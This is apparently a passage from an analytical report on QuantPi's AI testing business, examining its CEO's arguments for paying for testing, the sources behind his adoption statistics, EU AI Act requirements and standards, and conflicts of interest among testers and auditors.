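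One way to get the missing information is to ask candidates for it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares a hiring-software company's own matching model with several language models, using real résumés from people who had declared their race or gender. But people who choose to declare may differ from those who don't.

A tester can also alter the résumés, as QuantPi altered Unique's questions. Tambe and his colleagues did this after the selection rates in their study were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*. They changed résumés and interview transcripts in controlled ways and found that the models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men. A tester of Stepstone's recommender could change only the name and age on each résumé and compare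 the rankings, which would take far fewer candidates. But this would measure only how name and age affect the rankings. Older women on the platform may also have career breaks or older qualifications, and a tester would need their real résumés to check how well the recommender handles those.

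## How Adamidis argues that companies should pay for testing

Adamidis has to persuade companies that testing is worth the staff time and system access it requires. He made his case in March 2025 in *Why You Need Collaborative AI Governance to Accelerate Adoption* (Adamidis, 2025), published on Built In, a website for technology workers. He begins by claiming that most companies fail to get much value from AI, and he attributes much of the trouble to people and processes. Engineers care about how well a model performs, compliance staff about whether it meets the rules, and business leaders about whether it makes money. He doesn't want to remove these differences, but he thinks they cause friction and delay when each group works alone.

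In the loan example, a compliance officer might approve the model because it is 90% accurate on average. If she learns just before launch that typos reduce its accuracy for group B by 12 points, she may stop the project. Adamidis says companies have tried to share such facts through "endless meetings" and manual reports. If everyone could see early how a system behaves, including in unusual cases, they would have reason to trust it, and the company could adopt AI faster.

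He recommends that companies set up AI quality councils with members from several departments, consider appointing a chief AI officer, and train their staff. None of this requires new software, but he also claims that councils work much better when members arrive with information from "modern AI governance tools". QuantPi sells this kind of tool, though the article doesn't name its product.

### Where his two figures come from

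Adamidis correctly cites the consulting firm BCG for the claim that only 26% of companies can get beyond proofs of concept (small trials of an idea) and create tangible value. The figure appears in BCG's *AI Adoption in 2024* (2024) and comes from a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 59 countries. BCG's *Where's the Value in AI?* divides it into 22% of companies that were generating some value and 4% that were generating substantial value. Another 25% weren't doing much with AI. They make up about a third of the companies that fell short, and poor testing is unlikely to have held them back, since they had little to test.

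His second figure is less well supported. He writes that about 90% of generative AI projects failed to reach production (regular use), citing a report by the research firm Everest Group. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Moving Generative AI into Production* attributes the number to Everest's chief executive, Peter Bendor-Samuel, who estimated that around 90% of pilots "may never" reach production. In a blog post, Everest Group gives the failure rate as "somewhere between 70 and 90%". Adamidis may have had a different Everest report in mind, but these sources support only a rough estimate, with 90% as its upper end. The range matters because three times as many pilots succeed at a 70% failure rate as at 90%.

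Companies can also use generative AI widely even if their pilots have a high failure rate. Everest Group's *Capturing the Generative AI Pulse* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 22% of companies had deployed generative AI for at least one process and 61% were exploring or piloting it. A company that pilots ten ideas and keeps one belongs to the 22%, even though nine of its pilots failed. Dropping those nine may have been sensible, since companies run pilots partly to find out which ideas are bad.

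Adoption has grown since then. At the start of 2025, most organisations investing in AI had generative AI in production, according to S&P Global (2025). In July 2026, BCG's *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* reported gains in targeted areas, though most chief executives were struggling to extend them. *Turning AI Ambition into Enterprise-scale Impact*, from research that Everest Group did with the outsourcing company Concentrix, reports that half of large enterprises say their generative AI projects are stuck in the pilot phase. Adamidis's claim that companies struggle to scale AI is therefore better supported than his 90% figure.

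### Whether missing tests are to blame

These failure rates don't show why projects failed. BCG's survey supports Adamidis's point about people and processes, but the problems it found are not mainly about test evidence. According to Innovation Leader, a publication on corporate innovation, the biggest problem was establishing the return on investment, followed by ranking AI projects against other business concerns. CFO Dive reports that BCG advised companies to put two-thirds of their effort into people-related capabilities, which is a better argument for Adamidis's councils and training than for testing software.

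Testing could help with the return on investment, though. Suppose an assistant saves a bank's staff 10 minutes on each of 1,000 emails, or about 167 hours, and each faulty email takes an hour to fix. The assistant saves time overall only if fewer than 167 of the emails are faulty. If a test of 100 samples finds 5 faulty ones, the bank can be fairly confident that the assistant is worthwhile. If it finds 15, the margin of error is 7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 22%. That range includes the break-even rate of about 17%, so the bank needs a larger test. The bank couldn't use such a test to decide whether to spend its money on email or on detecting fraud.

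S&P Global lists skills shortages, a lack of targeted uses, rejection by users and poor accuracy as core challenges. Testing can expose poor accuracy, and good results might win over some sceptical users, but testing can't supply skills or find a use for the technology. Second-hand evidence also counts against Adamidis. *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, a blog post from the software company SAS, says an MIT report attributes failed pilots mainly to a "learning gap" and poor integration, not to the quality of the models.

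QuantPi says it has seen distrust hold back a sale of AI. CORDIS's *Innovating responsibly in an AI-driven era* reports that the market was slow to accept an AI system because people distrusted the black box, and that the team then came to combine testing with risk management and compliance. The article doesn't identify the system or the buyers.

Adamidis cites no comparison of similar projects with and without testing, which researchers would need to find out whether testing speeds adoption. Such a comparison might not support his argument, because a good test sometimes shows that a system shouldn't go live. If the bank cancels its loan model after finding the gap between groups, the test was probably worth the money, but the project still counts as a failure in the statistics. Adamidis's 2022 argument, that opaque systems are a legal and economic risk, explains the value of such a test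 better than his newer argument about speed.

### What the customer gets

QuantPi's platform includes PiCrystal, which runs the tests, and the AI Hub, where staff apparently read and manage the results. According to CORDIS, QuantPi collected feedback on both from data scientists, lawyers, product owners and executives during the first year of the EU grant. The platform turns test results into technical documentation and "audit-readiness reports".

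A customer can enter its own risk rules or choose a prepared set, such as the "EU AI Act Package" listed in QuantPi's OECD entry. The platform then links each requirement to measurements. For example, a bank might require that typos never lower accuracy by more than 5 points for any group, and link this rule to the robustness loss for each group. QuantPi says it also covers other rules and standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, and a voluntary risk framework from NIST.

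According to QuantPi's profile on an HPE sponsor page, the platform also connects to the tools companies already use to run models and to track risk and compliance. HPE shows QuantPi's logo among the partners for Private Cloud AI, its system for running AI on a customer's own premises. This could help QuantPi reach banks that can't send data elsewhere, but it doesn't show that HPE has checked the quality of the tests or that any bank has bought them.

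Adamidis's article and CORDIS's interview with Lukas Bieringer both describe what different readers need:

| Reader | According to Adamidis | According to CORDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Thorough tests of robustness, reliability and fairness | Detailed results by metric, subgroup and scenario |
| Legal and compliance staff | Audit documents and explanations of the model's behaviour | Links to clauses in laws and standards |
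| Business leaders | Likely effect on revenue and customers | Not listed |
| Management or governance leads | Overview of all AI systems, with risks and progress | View across all systems |
| Board | Not listed separately | A few indicators of remaining risk |

The empty cell for business leaders is awkward for Adamidis because those leaders have to work out the return on investment. A customer would have to convert PiCrystal's scores into monetary amounts itself, as in the email example.

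Bieringer told CORDIS that "all views must derive from the same statistical evidence base", so that anyone can trace a statement made to the board back to a test result. If the board reads that the loan model is fair, a director could find that this refers to the 8-point gap on clean text, not the 18-point gap on text with typos. But any error in a shared base reaches everyone. If the bank's labels are wrong, the engineers, the lawyers and the board will all agree, and their agreement will seem to confirm the mistaken result.

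According to the same article, QuantPi leaves it to people to set the limits, define what a system is for, and decide whether to deploy, delay or withdraw it. This division of work is sensible, but it means a company can buy thorough tests and still set limits that let a bad system through.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

QuantPi's other selling point is that the EU AI Act will require some companies to test their AI. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and judging whether people are creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Stepstone's recommender and the bank's loan model would probably count as high-risk, but Unique's investment assistant probably wouldn't, so testing it is more of a choice.

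Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Article 10 requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for harmful biases. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider, usually the developer, has set in advance. PiCrystal's scores fit these requirements well, but the Act doesn't set a passing score. The bank's loan model, which loses 12 points of robustness for group B, fails if the bank allows a loss of 5 points for any group and passes if it allows 15.

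Companies have more time to prepare than when Adamidis wrote his article. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to its preamble, the delay was due to standards, guidance and national authorities arriving late. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring platform with an older recommender may therefore not legally need QuantPi's tests for years.

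The amendment also relaxed the duty behind Adamidis's advice on training. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Another change may help QuantPi. The amendment lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data would be enough. The Unique pilot lacked such data. The law forbids other parties to access the data, so a bank couldn't simply send it to an outside tester. But the bank could run the tests itself on its own computers, which QuantPi says its software allows.

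### Auditors and missing standards

Bieringer sees a lack of evidence as the main gap. He told CORDIS that many companies know the rules but can't produce "technical evidence of conformity that holds up" before a notified body or an auditor. A *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve one. The provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment, though regulators can ask for the evidence later. Bieringer's point about notified bodies therefore applies mainly to biometrics and to regulated products such as medical devices.

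He also said that harmonised standards were "missing to date". European standards bodies write these technical standards at the request of the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A standard on accuracy would give the bank a much clearer target than the word "appropriate".

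Bieringer's statement is slightly out of date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard in July. The standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises, documents and controls the development of its systems, so a company could follow it and still not know how many errors its loan model is allowed to make.

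The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. Two more drafts, *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging, are scheduled for publication in January and May 2027. None of the major published standards listed by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, is about testing accuracy or robustness. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that get a positive response in the comment round. They will deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first versions may therefore change soon after they appear.

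Until a standard for accuracy and robustness takes effect, the "EU AI Act Package" has to rely on QuantPi's own reading of what the Act requires in those areas. A good result is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that a system complies. The Act also requires things that a black-box test can't measure, such as human oversight. In February 2024, Müller wrote on CISPA's website that the platform verifies that systems can pass the tests for compliance with EU standards. The Act wasn't yet in force, and the first harmonised standard under it was more than two years away. QuantPi's phrase "audit-readiness" is more accurate than Müller's claim, because an auditor still has to decide whether the system complies.

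### Who checks the tester

QuantPi earns more if companies believe they need tests, which is a reason to check Adamidis's figures but not to dismiss his argument. The conflict of interest is more serious once a client is paying, because the client usually wants a good result and can get one by choosing easy test questions or leaving out a group that its model serves badly.

*Unique x QuantPi* (2025), published by the AI Verify Foundation, reports that the two companies agreed on what to test in their pilot. They did not measure several of the risks they had identified, though there is no sign that they avoided hard tests on purpose. QuantPi's OECD entry says that the platform measures every model "in the same consistent way", which should make results harder to tailor. But QuantPi's report to the EU lists customisable test suites among the achievements of the grant's first year. A bank needs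 some freedom to choose tests that suit loans, but a client can also use that freedom to get a flattering result.

The closest QuantPi comes to a reply is bringing in outside auditors. In March 2024 it began offering audits by BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, through its platform. In *BABL AI and QuantPi Announce Partnership* (Werner, 2024), BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, said that auditors need "detailed visibility" into a company's systems and that the partnership would provide it without disrupting clients' work. Adamidis said that QuantPi would contribute the technical expertise and BABL AI its knowledge of auditing and certification. The HPE profile also mentions "leading certifiers" who can offer services on top of the platform, but doesn't name them.

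Having a separate firm judge the results is better than having QuantPi do it, as long as the auditor can reject QuantPi's tests and run others. The announcement calls BABL AI's audits independent, but doesn't say whether its auditors have that freedom or whether QuantPi takes a share of their fees. An auditor that finds clients through QuantPi's platform also has a reason to be lenient about QuantPi's tests. A bank could reduce both problems by hiring the auditor itself and having it choose the test data and approve the thresholds before anyone runs PiCrystal.
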